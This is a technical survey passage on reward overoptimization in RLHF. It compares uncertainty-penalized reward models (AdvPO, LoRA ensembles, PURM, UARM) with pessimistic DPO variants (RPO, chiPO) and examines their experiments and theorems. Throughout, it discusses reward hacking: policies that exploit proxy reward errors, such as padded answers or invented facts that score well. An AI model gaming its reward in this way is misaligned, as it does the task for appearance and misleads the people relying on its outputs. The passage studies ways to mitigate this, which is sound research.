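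Coste and colleagues observed robustness to λ, which suggests that a rough uncertainty estimate may be enough to steer a policy away from the worst disagreements. A better estimate would require many more reward models, each of which has to score every response during training. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives the memory and computation this takes as the reason to look for uncertainty estimates that need only one reward model.

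## The case for estimating uncertainty inside one reward model

An ensemble uses resources that could instead go into one larger reward model, which also tends to delay and raise the peak. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to compute a lower confidence bound with only one full reward model.

The substitutes measure different things. AdvPO measures how far a response lies from the preference data. Low-rank ensembles measure disagreement among small add-ons to one shared model. Reward models that output a distribution mostly measure how inconsistent the labels are. A penalty based on any of these measures helps only if the measure is larger where the reward model is wrong.

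### Uncertainty from the last layer

In a reward model, a large network turns the prompt and response into an embedding e, which is a list of d numbers. A final layer, the reward head, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, so r = φᵀe, where φ is the list of weights. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, proposes adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). AdvPO treats the embeddings as more reliable than the head's weights, because the embeddings draw on enormous amounts of text while the weights come only from the preference data. It therefore attributes all the uncertainty to φ.

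To estimate it, the method first summarizes the preference data in a matrix,

M = c·I + Σ e·eᵀ,

where the sum runs over every response in the data and the constant c makes M invertible. The uncertainty of a new response is then

U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b sets the overall scale. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, b were 1, and M were diagonal with entries 100 and 4, because the training responses had much larger values in the first entry. A response with embedding (2, 0) would have an uncertainty of √(4/100) = 0.2, and a response with embedding (0, 2) an uncertainty of √(4/4) = 1.

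Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the gap between true and estimated reward is at most the uncertainty U plus a constant, with a chosen probability. The method drops the constant, which covers errors in the embeddings. If the embedding does not distinguish a correct airport distance from an invented one, the two answers get the same reward and the same uncertainty.

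M can also make U too small, because it adds up the embeddings of single responses, while comparisons provide information only about differences between the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair had about the same length, the data would contain almost no information about the value of length, yet M could be large in that direction and U small. The Bayesian version of the same idea in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, avoids this by summing over differences.

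The estimate takes very little compute. M⁻¹ is computed only once, and each response then takes about d² multiplications. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with d = 4,096, that is about 17 million multiplications, compared with billions for each token the reward model processes.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives a related bound for a linear head on fixed embeddings, allowing annotators to differ in reliability. The paper uses it in best-of-n sampling, keeping the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. The expected shortfall from the best available choice shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

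### A penalty on the whole policy

The simplest use of U is to subtract it from each response's reward, as UWO does with the ensemble variance. AdvPO proceeds differently:

1. It defines a confidence region, the set of all weights φ for which √((φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂)) ≤ b, where φ̂ is the learned head. The region is narrow in directions where M is large.
2. It finds the weights in that region that give the current policy the lowest average reward relative to a set of reference responses.
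3. It updates the policy against those weights, and repeats the search as the policy changes.

In symbols, the policy maximizes

min over φ of (E_π[φᵀe] − E_ref[φᵀe]) − β·KL.

Let g be the policy's average embedding minus that of the reference responses. The term in parentheses is then gᵀφ, and its minimum over the region has an exact formula,

gᵀφ̂ − b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The penalty thus depends on how far the policy's average has moved in poorly covered directions. For the update, each response receives the reward φ̂ᵀe − b·eᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where the second term lowers the reward if the response lies in the direction the policy has drifted.

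In the two-entry example, suppose a policy produces responses with embeddings (0, 2) and (0, −2) equally often, and the reference average is (0, 0). A response-by-response penalty subtracts 1 from the reward of each response. AdvPO subtracts nothing from the policy's average reward, because any error in the second weight overrates one response exactly as much as it underrates the other. If the policy begins to favor (0, 2), AdvPO subtracts 1 from that response's reward and adds 1 to the other's, which counteracts the shift.

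Zhang and colleagues prove that, at the same b, the penalty on the average never exceeds the average of the separate penalties. Under the method's assumptions, both penalties give valid lower bounds on the policy's true average reward, and AdvPO's is tighter. Lowering the coefficient of the response-by-response penalty would also soften it, but it would still reduce the scores of both responses in the example.

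Subtracting the reward of the reference responses can also change which policy is best, because it changes which weights are worst. It would not change the best policy if φ were fixed. A policy whose average embedding matches that of the references is not penalized.

### What AdvPO gained

The first experiment followed the gold-model design, with gold models of 13 billion parameters and proxies and policies of 7 billion. It used Anthropic's HH dialogues and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Zhang and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the pairs and set the KL coefficient to zero to provoke overoptimization. Under PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell within 1,500 steps. Under AdvPO, it stayed high and the policy remained at a small KL divergence. The paper plots these curves but doesn't report the peak values. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, and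 the PPO run had none. The experiment therefore can't show whether AdvPO did better because it used uncertainty to decide where to restrain the policy or because it restrained the policy at all.

The second experiment used human preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people voted whenever its two judgments conflicted or it rated the pair a tie. The test covered 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts.

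| Comparison | Dialogue: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| AdvPO against subtracting U from each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
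| AdvPO against a low-rank ensemble of five | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| Subtracting U from each response, against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO also uses them, AdvPO's margin falls from 57 percentage points to 16, with a standard error of about 10 on 100 posts. The results don't include a comparison between AdvPO without references and subtracting U from each response's reward, which would isolate the effect of the whole-policy penalty.

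The rule for choosing checkpoints also favored AdvPO. For PPO, the experimenters kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which keeps rising during overoptimization. For AdvPO, they kept one with high reward whose uncertainty was no longer rising. Part of AdvPO's margin might disappear if PPO's checkpoint were chosen using the same uncertainty signal. AdvPO's b² can be set without gold scores, though. The experimenters picked it from 1, 5, 10 and 15 by checking whether uncertainty leveled off and validation reward stayed high.

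### Low-rank ensembles and averaged weights

Another way to save memory is to keep the ensemble but make its members small. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a correction to each. A d × d matrix W becomes W + BA, where A has few rows and B has few columns, so the corrections often have less than 1% as many parameters as the model. Five members can then share one frozen model.

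The members also share most of their errors. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that plain LoRA ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, so they added a diversity term to the training objective. This term stacks the members' A matrices and favors a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the overall size of the entries. For two members whose A is a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The term makes the members' parameters differ, but it does not guarantee that they disagree about the responses they misjudge.

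The policy's reward is

r̄ − λ·(u − ū),

where r̄ is the members' mean score, u their standard deviation and ū the average of u over all responses seen so far. A response with below-average uncertainty receives a small bonus. Zhai and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot do this job alone. Its charge on a response is β·log(π/π_ref), which is small or even negative for a bad response that the policy rarely produces. If the reward model overrates such a response, little stops the policy from learning it.

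They tested the method on TL;DR, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a 350-million-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model that relabeled the data. They also ran it on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues with 7-billion-parameter models, and report that the penalty eliminated overoptimization and raised gold reward. The dialogue result is harder to interpret because the reward model learned from human labels and the gold model was a separate 3-billion-parameter model, so some of the difference between proxy and gold reward reflects disagreement between the gold model and the human labelers. In Zhang's comparison, the low-rank ensemble did worst of the methods compared with AdvPO on both datasets, even though the experimenters tried it with and without the original recipe and reported the better result. Every ensemble member must still score every response, so the low-rank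 design mainly saves memory.

To make a weight-averaged reward model (WARM), Ramé and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model and average their weights into a single model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists WARM among ensembles, but WARM has no uncertainty penalty. If the models differed only in their linear heads, averaging their weights would give exactly the mean of their scores. For whole networks this holds only approximately, and it depends on the models starting from the same pretrained model. WARM is therefore roughly as robust as the ensemble mean and takes only as much compute to run as one reward model, but it doesn't measure how much the original models disagree.

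### Reward models that output a distribution

Hahami and colleagues think a reward model should output a distribution over rewards, since their pessimistic formula requires one. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train such a model directly from comparisons. Their model, PURM, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability of preferring the first response to the second is the average of the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂².

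Training on the recorded choices sets the spread as well as the mean. If the preferred response leads by 2, the formula gives 0.88. If its lead is instead equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average falls to 0.74, so training favors a smaller spread. If the preferred response trails by 2, the formula gives 0.12, and making it equally likely to trail by 0 or 4 raises the average to 0.26. The spread therefore grows where the labels contradict the model's ranking.

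Sun and colleagues do not subtract σ itself. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient,

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²))·exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

which is 1 for identical distributions and near 0 for distant ones. The uncertainty u is the average overlap with up to a million recent responses, and the policy receives μ − λu with λ = 10.

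Under this definition, an extreme score reduces the penalty even when the score is wrong. Suppose every recent response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Another such response overlaps completely and receives −10. A response with mean 4 and the same standard deviation has an overlap of 0.135 and receives 2.65, so the penalty widens its lead from 4 to 12.65. Even with a standard deviation of 4, it would lead by 8.6. Real responses vary more, which weakens the effect.

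Sun and colleagues nevertheless report the location and height of each peak, which many other studies omit. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, optimized a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO, and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The untrained policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

| Reward used | Step of the peak | Win rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
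| Ensemble of five, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble of five, WCO | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble of five, UWO | 896 | 47.8% |
| BRME, one model with several output heads | 832 | 40.7% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% in training steps and left it about as high as before, while PURM delayed it by 50% and raised it by 5.6 percentage points. A later peak does not necessarily occur at a larger KL divergence, and the figures don't include the spread across training runs. Subtracting λσ worked less well than subtracting the overlap. As the example above suggests, PURM's gain may come partly from how its penalty reshapes the reward, and the win rates don't show how much comes from that rather than from better uncertainty estimates. PURM requires almost nothing extra, only one more output and a running record of recent scores.

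### Conformal intervals in GRPO

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a method for GRPO. GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the response's group. In the paper's example, a group of four responses has a mean reward of 9. A good short answer scores 8 and gets an advantage of −0.15, while a padded, repetitive one scores 20 and gets 1.66.

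The reward model learns from numerical ratings instead of comparisons, and estimates a series of quantiles of the rating a response would receive. A calibration step then uses held-out ratings to set how many neighboring quantile bands an interval must span to contain the true rating 90% of the time. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that coverage without assuming anything about the shape of the errors, but it requires new responses to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Optimization moves the policy away from that distribution.

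The width of the interval, w, gives a noise variance v = (w/1.645)² for each response. (For normal errors the full width spans 3.29 standard deviations, so the printed formula overstates the variance fourfold.) Subtracting the group's average noise variance from its total variance leaves an estimate S of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

[S/(S + v)]·(r − m)/√S.

Suppose the padded answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1. The padded answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the good answer's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the outlier still raises the group's mean and the smaller √S magnifies the good answer's shortfall from it. If the outlier's noise variance exceeded about 173, S would drop to nearly zero and the whole group would barely affect the policy. Giving uncertain scores less weight in the mean would reduce the outlier's effect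 on it.

The method adds little computation, since one pass gives every quantile. The reported experiments test only how well the reward model predicts ratings, although Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking. They report no gold-reward curve or win rate to compare with standard GRPO, and they leave broader tests in RL to future work.

### Is uncertainty higher where the reward is wrong?

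The AdvPO experiment tests this most directly. During PPO, Zhang and colleagues recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and U every ten steps, and found that U rose as the two rewards diverged. Any quantity that climbs during training, such as the KL divergence, would show some correlation with that gap, but the other uncertainty estimates tracked it less well than U. On summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models did not help. Between steps 100 and 500, when the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, the estimate from a Gaussian process, which also uses embeddings, rose sharply but U did not. A more demanding test would compare responses from the same training step, because the policy has to choose between those.

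Sun and colleagues ran two tests of PURM's uncertainty estimate without using it to train a policy. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as it should if it tracks inconsistent labels. It was also higher on mathematics, legal, Chinese and Japanese text than on ordinary chat, whereas the ensemble's estimate hardly changed. However, they computed each dataset's uncertainty from the overlap among its own responses, so a high value could mean only that the model gave unfamiliar responses similar scores.

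Pan and colleagues kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the predicted ratings fit the true ones. On HelpSteer, one of three rating datasets, UARM explained 54% of the variance, against 53% for the best competing method and 36% on a random half without uncertainty estimates. UARM also performed best on the other two datasets. The intervals identify reliable predictions, at least among responses like those in the calibration set.

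Zhai and colleagues used expected calibration error, which checks, for example, whether responses given an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time. This tests only the predicted preference, so a model can pass even if u is unrelated to its mistakes. *RewardUQ* also checks the upper and lower bounds on each preference. Very wide bounds would pass trivially, so it adds a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The Bayesian head scored best in most settings, but it scored worse than full LoRA ensembles when its embeddings came from a general language model instead of one already trained to score responses. This gives some support to AdvPO, which takes its embeddings from a trained reward model. *RewardUQ* included no reinforcement learning.

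Even a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate gives only the likely size of an error, not its direction. Suppose an unusual answer truly deserves its score of 3 and has an uncertainty of 1, while a familiar answer scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Their lower bounds are 2.0 and 2.3, so the policy learns the worse answer. An overrated unusual answer would lose the same amount, so the penalty helps only if such answers are common enough among the high scorers. A poorly calibrated estimate penalizes good unusual answers without a matching reduction in errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that too large a confidence region makes the policy worse for this reason. With λ = 50 instead of 10, Sun's policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

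## The case for pessimism where preference data are thin

AdvPO penalizes a policy for drifting in directions that the preference data hardly cover. Research on offline learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset, treats that lack of coverage as the central problem. On this view, overoptimization comes from favoring responses whose high scores no comparison supports, which is a form of extremal Goodhart.

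Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, consider two possible causes of overoptimization. The comparisons may contain too little information, in which case changing the objective would not help, or existing objectives may use the information badly. They argue for the second, because offline reinforcement learning theory already has algorithms that cope with patchy data. Those algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they judge each policy by the worst case consistent with the data. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses also reduces overoptimization, but Huang and colleagues consider this too expensive in many settings.

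### Why it is enough to cover one good policy

Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C. Take the ratio of a response's probability under a policy π to its probability under the reference policy, which they assume wrote the responses in the dataset, and average it over the policy's own responses:

C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The reference policy has C = 1, and a larger value means worse coverage. Suppose the reference policy gives three answers to a prompt with probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%. A policy that always gives the first answer has C = 2, while one that always gives the third has C = 1,000.

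The coefficient matters because it limits how much of the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Let e be the error in a response's reward and z the probability ratio. The average size of the error over the new policy's responses equals the average of z·|e| over the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that is at most

√(C · E_ref[e²]).

If the root-mean-square error on reference responses is 0.1, the average error for a policy with C = 100 is at most 1 point.

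KL divergence gives no such limit. For example, a response that the reference policy produces once in a billion times and that the reward model overrates by 10 points will almost certainly be missing from the dataset, and it adds only 10⁻⁷ to the mean squared error. A policy that gives this response 10% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a C of 10 million but a KL divergence of only 1.7 nats. The reward model overrates this policy by one point on average.

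Suppose the estimated reward of each policy π is within U(π) of its true reward, where U(π) is larger for policies the data cover less well. Both rewards are measured relative to the reference policy's average, since comparisons reveal only differences. If a method picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimated reward, the true reward of π̂ can fall short of that of a good policy π* by up to U(π*) + U(π̂). Nobody knows π̂ in advance, so a guarantee needs U to be small for every policy the method might pick, which researchers call all-policy coverage.

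A pessimistic method picks the policy that maximizes estimated reward minus U. The chosen policy's true reward is at least this difference. The difference is at least as large for the chosen policy as for π*, and for π* it is at least the true reward minus 2U(π*). The resulting bound doesn't depend on the chosen policy's margin, so the data need to cover only π*, a condition called single-policy coverage. In the example with three answers, if the first is the best, the required amount of data scales with 2 under pessimism and with 1,000 without it.

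### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Most of the methods built on this theory modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons and skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x).

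Any policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, known as its implicit reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it is

−log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

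Minimizing the DPO loss raises the odds of preferred responses over rejected ones, relative to the reference policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that the resulting policy can still favor the rejected response. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy favored the worse response by 1,000 to 1, the ideal policy still favors it by about 7 to 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives, and they add a constraint to rule out such policies. Their conclusion seems too strong, because the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the ideal policy favors. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods would end at the same policy. The example does show that neither method guarantees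 a policy that favors the responses people prefer.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov and colleagues, tested whether DPO overoptimizes even though it never queries a reward model on new text. It also tested IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same quantity. If m is the difference inside σ above, DPO uses −log σ(m), IPO uses (m − 1)² and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m). Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β to give different KL budgets. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones.

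For all three losses, the win rate rose with the KL budget and then fell. In the runs with wide budgets, quality usually peaked after only a quarter of the data, about 23,000 comparisons, then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. No run had seen any comparison twice by then, so memorizing repeated examples cannot explain the decline. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference policy and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, possibly because the IPO loss rises again once m passes its target. With 256 posts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3 points, so small differences between neighboring runs mean little. But the rise and fall recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC gave a similar pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogues.

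A quadratic in d, the form Gao's team used for best-of-n, fit these results about as well as Gao's reinforcement-learning curve. The data therefore confirm a peak but don't show which formula describes the decline, and the two formulas give very different gold rewards far beyond the peak.

A developer would also have had trouble finding the peak from training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out comparisons predicted the win rate well. They also added a length penalty to DPO to address one known fault, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized, perhaps more than before.

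### What the DPO loss leaves open

The cause may be what the comparisons leave undetermined. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one prompt and three possible responses: good, middling and bad, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy produces them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which the good response beat the middling one.

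The DPO loss is then log(1 + (π(middling)/π(good))^β). Any policy that never gives the middling response minimizes it, however the policy divides the remaining probability. Always giving the good response minimizes the loss, but so does giving the good and bad responses half the time each. The second policy's average reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675.

A separate reward model would also lack information about the bad response, because nobody compared that response with anything, and it would generalize from other examples instead. In DPO, the policy's own weights do the generalizing, so a bad guess about an unseen response immediately becomes a high probability of producing it. Rafailov and colleagues reproduced this in a small setting where a network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. After training on three demonstrations and one comparison, all three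 losses moved much of the probability onto a few sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the comparison, though the DPO results varied a lot between runs.

### RPO

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, regularized preference optimization (RPO), begins with an adversary who chooses the reward function. The adversary wants the current policy to look bad but has to pay for contradicting the data. The policy maximizes

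min over r of { η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π, π_ref)) + L(r) },

where L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss of r on the comparisons. The policy "base" supplies a baseline for the rewards. The weight η sets how much the adversary cares about lowering the policy's reward compared with fitting the data. AdvPO works in a similar way, but its adversary changes only the last layer and must stay inside a fixed region.

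As written, the objective would require searching for a new reward function at every step. It reduces to something much simpler:

1. Swap the order, so that the adversary chooses r first and the policy responds. Under certain conditions, this leads to the same policy.
2. For a fixed r, the best response is the familiar policy π_r = π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is β·log Z. The adversary therefore minimizes η·E_base[β·log Z − r] + L(r).
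3. By the equation for the implicit reward, β·log Z − r equals −β·log(π_r/π_ref). The first term becomes ηβ·E_base[−log π_r] plus a constant, and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

The final objective is the DPO loss plus ηβ times the average negative log-probability of the baseline's responses, which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. When the baseline consists of the dataset's preferred responses, as in Liu's experiments, RPO runs DPO while also training the model to imitate those responses. In the example, the extra term is −ηβ·log π(good), which selects the policy that always gives the good response. Adjusting β in DPO could not do this because, as Liu and colleagues explain, β changes only the size of each training update, while the supervised term also changes its direction.

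One objection to the swap in the first step is that it requires something close to a convex set of reward functions, so that a blend of any two is also available to the adversary. A linear head on fixed embeddings satisfies this, but the average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same size. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised term can lose its single-policy guarantee. A very large network can approximate many such averages, so the objection may matter less in practice than the proof suggests.

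Liu and colleagues tested RPO by repeating the training of two public 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr beta and Zephyr Gemma, with η = 0.005 and otherwise the same settings as DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answer to DPO's in 56% of 150 usable comparisons for Zephyr beta and 54% for Zephyr Gemma. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly different from a tie. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10, RPO scored 7.38 to DPO's 7.28 for Zephyr beta and 7.92 to 7.69 for Zephyr Gemma. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 23.3% for Zephyr beta, compared with 21.2% for DPO, and 15.5% for Zephyr Gemma, compared with 15.4%. The differences are small, but all of them favor RPO.

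The paper shows that preferred responses keep a higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO, and presents this as evidence of reduced overoptimization. But RPO's extra term directly rewards a higher log-probability for preferred responses, so this would happen whether or not quality improved. A falling log-probability is also a doubtful sign of overoptimization. In Rafailov's experiments, win rates at first rose as preferred responses became less likely, and dropped only after their likelihood had fallen past a certain point.

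### A penalty on the probability ratio

χPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the structure of DPO but changes the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The KL penalty charges each response β·log z, where z is its probability ratio. A response that has become 148 times more likely costs only 5β. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty, half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. This equals (C − 1)/2, so the penalty is on the coverage coefficient itself, up to a constant.

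The new loss follows from asking when no small shift of probability between responses could improve the objective. With both penalties, the cost per unit of reference probability is β·f(z), where

f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z·log z.

At the best policy, r − β·f′(z) must be the same for every response to a prompt, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would help. The derivative of f is z + log z, so

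r = β·(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

In DPO, the same calculation gives r = β·log z plus a constant. χPO therefore replaces each log z in the DPO loss with z + log z. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range. χPO keeps the KL term because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the equation for r no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same guarantee.

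The two rules hardly differ for bad responses but differ greatly for good ones. The table gives the factor by which each rule multiplies a response's probability, ignoring the normalizing constant.

| r/β | KL rule (DPO) | χPO rule |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 148 | 3.7 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 7.9 |

Errors in the reward therefore have less effect, and one spurious high score can no longer dominate the policy. With β = 0.1, overrating a response by 1 point adds at most 10 to its ratio, whereas the KL rule would multiply its odds by about 22,000.

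χPO also reduces the effect of deserved high scores. Suppose a response has a reward of 5 and the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 times, while every other response has a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives this response almost always, but the ideal χPO policy gives it only about 0.47% of the time. Raising that to half the time would require lowering β to about 0.001, where a 1-point reward error could raise the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability by as much as 1,000.

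Huang and colleagues show that χPO limits the ratio of a response's probability under the selected policy to its probability under the reference policy to roughly 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the true reward. This also limits the KL divergence between the policies, to about 4 nats when R = 5 and β = 0.1. A KL penalty with a high enough β could also keep a policy within 4 nats, so the case for χPO depends on which deviations each method allows within that limit. A KL penalty only slightly penalizes a policy for putting a little probability on responses that are extremely rare under the reference policy, while χPO penalizes this more heavily. Huang and colleagues construct an example in which DPO either overoptimizes or is far too cautious at every β, while χPO does well with a suitable β.

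### Penalties on uncertain pairs and unfamiliar tokens

Developers can also add an explicit uncertainty estimate to DPO. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) subtract an uncertainty u(y) from the reward in the RLHF objective and rederive the DPO loss, which adds the term u(y_w) − u(y_l) to the difference inside σ. The model therefore learns less from a pair when the preferred response is the more uncertain one. If both responses are equally uncertain, the terms cancel and the loss for that pair is the same as in standard DPO.

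The preferred version avoids the cancellation by multiplying each reward by e^(−u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the loss, this multiplies the implicit reward β·log z by e^(u/τ), which is equivalent to giving uncertain responses a larger KL coefficient. Their probabilities move closer to those of the reference policy, whether they would otherwise be higher or lower. For example, a factor of 0.5 changes a reward of −2 to −1, so the penalty makes an uncertain bad response more likely than it would otherwise be.

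Houliston and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, on Anthropic's dialogues and computed u from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a different 90% of the data. On 500 test prompts, the mean reward was −0.001 for DPO, 0.021 for the best subtracted penalty and 0.099 for the best multiplied one, with standard errors of about 0.011. However, these rewards appear to come from the same ensemble that supplied the penalty, so the gains show higher scores from that ensemble, whose preferences matched only 67% of held-out human choices. Both penalties also act only on responses in the dataset. They can reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but in the three-response example they would leave the bad response as unconstrained as before.

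*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, by Dai and colleagues, handles unseen responses token by token during reinforcement learning. The method trains one network to score responses and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. A token counts as supported if the network gives it a positive probability given the preceding text. A standard language model gives every token some positive probability, so in practice the method needs a cutoff. The method updates PPO's critic as usual for supported tokens and assigns every unsupported token the lowest possible value.

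The policy thus learns to avoid unsupported tokens, whatever reward the finished response would have received. Once it stops producing them, the values of supported tokens are the same as in ordinary training. This is the main argument for the method over KL penalties and ensembles, which lower the reward of familiar and unfamiliar responses alike. Dai and colleagues prove that the policy keeps improving until it is the best, as measured by the proxy reward, of those that use only supported tokens. The proof therefore doesn't rule out errors that the reward model makes on familiar text.

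Measurements by Dai and colleagues also support the diagnosis. They collected responses from throughout RLHF training and paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens, about the same rate as on its own test set, but on 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens, not much better than chance. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on. Part of the gap may come from timing, because later responses have also been through more selection for high proxy scores. A comparison within one training step would separate the two effects. Dai and colleagues report that their method prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives.

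Checking tokens one at a time for support in the preference data will miss some unfamiliar responses. An invented airport distance, for example, uses common digits where a number is expected, so the data could support every token even though the reward model cannot judge the response as a whole.

### What the theorems guarantee about the peak

The theorems for RPO and χPO bound regret, the amount by which the trained policy's true average reward falls short of some comparison policy's. For χPO with a well-chosen β, regret is at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly the data cover the comparison policy. RPO's bound grows with the square of its own coverage measure, but it also shrinks as 1/√n, so halving either bound takes four times as much data.

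The reference policy has C = 1, so with enough data, χPO cannot return a policy much worse than the one it started from. This guarantee is useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training. But the theorems apply to the policy that minimizes the loss, and training may pass through better policies before reaching it. The theorems don't establish at what KL divergence gold reward peaks, or whether the peak is higher than that of a DPO run stopped at the right moment.

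The constants also make the bounds too large to be useful. RPO's bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 if true rewards range from 0 to 5 (R = 5). With 60,000 comparisons, the bound on regret is then more than 50, although regret cannot exceed 5. χPO's bound has a similar factor, e^(2R), which Huang and colleagues regard as unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model. When people almost always prefer one response, it is hard to tell from their choices how much higher its reward is.

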